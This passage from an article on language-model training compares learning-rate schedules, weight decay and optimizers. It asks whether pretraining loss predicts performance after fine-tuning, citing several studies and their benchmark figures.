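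Li and colleagues explain the reversal with a ratio. They take the gap between the model's score for the correct token and its average score for the wrong tokens, then divide it by the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. A larger ratio should make predictions harder to disturb. Muon had the larger ratio at small data budgets, and AdamW had the larger ratio at large ones.

Weight decay is another example. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied it in five groups of models with up to 4 billion parameters. In four groups, the value that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. In the group that trained longest, at 140 tokens per parameter, 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning and 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss.

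### Reasons to keep the decay

Many people use released models without fine-tuning them, and they benefit directly from a lower pretraining loss. Before fine-tuning, Yano and colleagues' best 1-billion-parameter model trained with a decaying learning rate averaged 59.7 on seven general tests, compared with 58.0 for the constant-rate model. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 67.1 and 66.3. These gaps of 1.7 and 0.8 points are at least as large as some of the constant-rate models' gains after fine-tuning.

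The constant-rate models also trailed the best decayed models on MMLU after fine-tuning, by 0.8 points at the smaller size and 1.0 at the larger, so a developer who cares most about general knowledge might still prefer decay. The experiments do not cover reinforcement learning, which many developers use after fine-tuning on examples.

With WSD, a developer can save a copy of the model before the decay begins, release the decayed model for direct use, and offer the earlier copy to people who plan to fine-tune. The earlier copy has seen fewer tokens than a run that stays at the constant rate to the end, so it may not match Yano and colleagues' results exactly. Storing it costs almost nothing, and users can test both versions on their own task.

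### Pretraining loss as a guide to ability

Forecasters often use scaling laws to predict a future model's loss, then treat a lower loss as a sign of greater ability. This works reasonably well across large differences in scale. For Yano and colleagues' WSD models with decay to zero, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered the loss from 2.360 to 2.005 nats and raised MMLU after fine-tuning from 36.7 to 43.7. No change of schedule in that experiment raised MMLU by close to seven points.

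The relationship is less reliable when the schedule changes. A line through those two WSD models predicts an MMLU score of 41.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model with the constant schedule, given its loss of 2.119, but the model scored 42.7. A line through two points gives only a rough estimate, but here the estimated harm from omitting decay was too high even on MMLU, where decay helped.

Even among schedules with decay, small differences in pretraining loss can be a poor guide to performance after fine-tuning. At 8 billion parameters, the six decayed models rank in nearly the same order by pretraining loss as by average score after fine-tuning, but at 1 billion, the model with the lowest loss had the worst score.

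In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of comparison more broadly, using 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model. When they compared variants in pairs, the one with lower perplexity was better after fine-tuning only 33 to 38 percent of the time, worse than chance. Scores on question-answering tasks with a few examples in the prompt picked the better variant 70 to 77 percent of the time. However, the variants differed in their data and training objectives, not their schedules. Some had learned to fill in missing passages, which could hurt their next-token perplexity without making them worse to fine-tune. The result is a warning about using perplexity to compare models of the same size, but it doesn't measure how misleading perplexity would be after a change of schedule.

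A forecaster could therefore misread a change in training practice. If a developer stopped decaying the learning rate because its models were slightly better after fine-tuning, its pretraining losses might rise by a tenth of a nat. On a scaling curve, that would look like a large loss of efficiency, even though the final models had improved. Watts and colleagues suggest using scaling laws to predict which settings give the best model after fine-tuning, rather than after pretraining. That would require also fine-tuning the small models in a scaling study, with a separate learning-rate search for each and enough repeated runs to detect differences of about a point.
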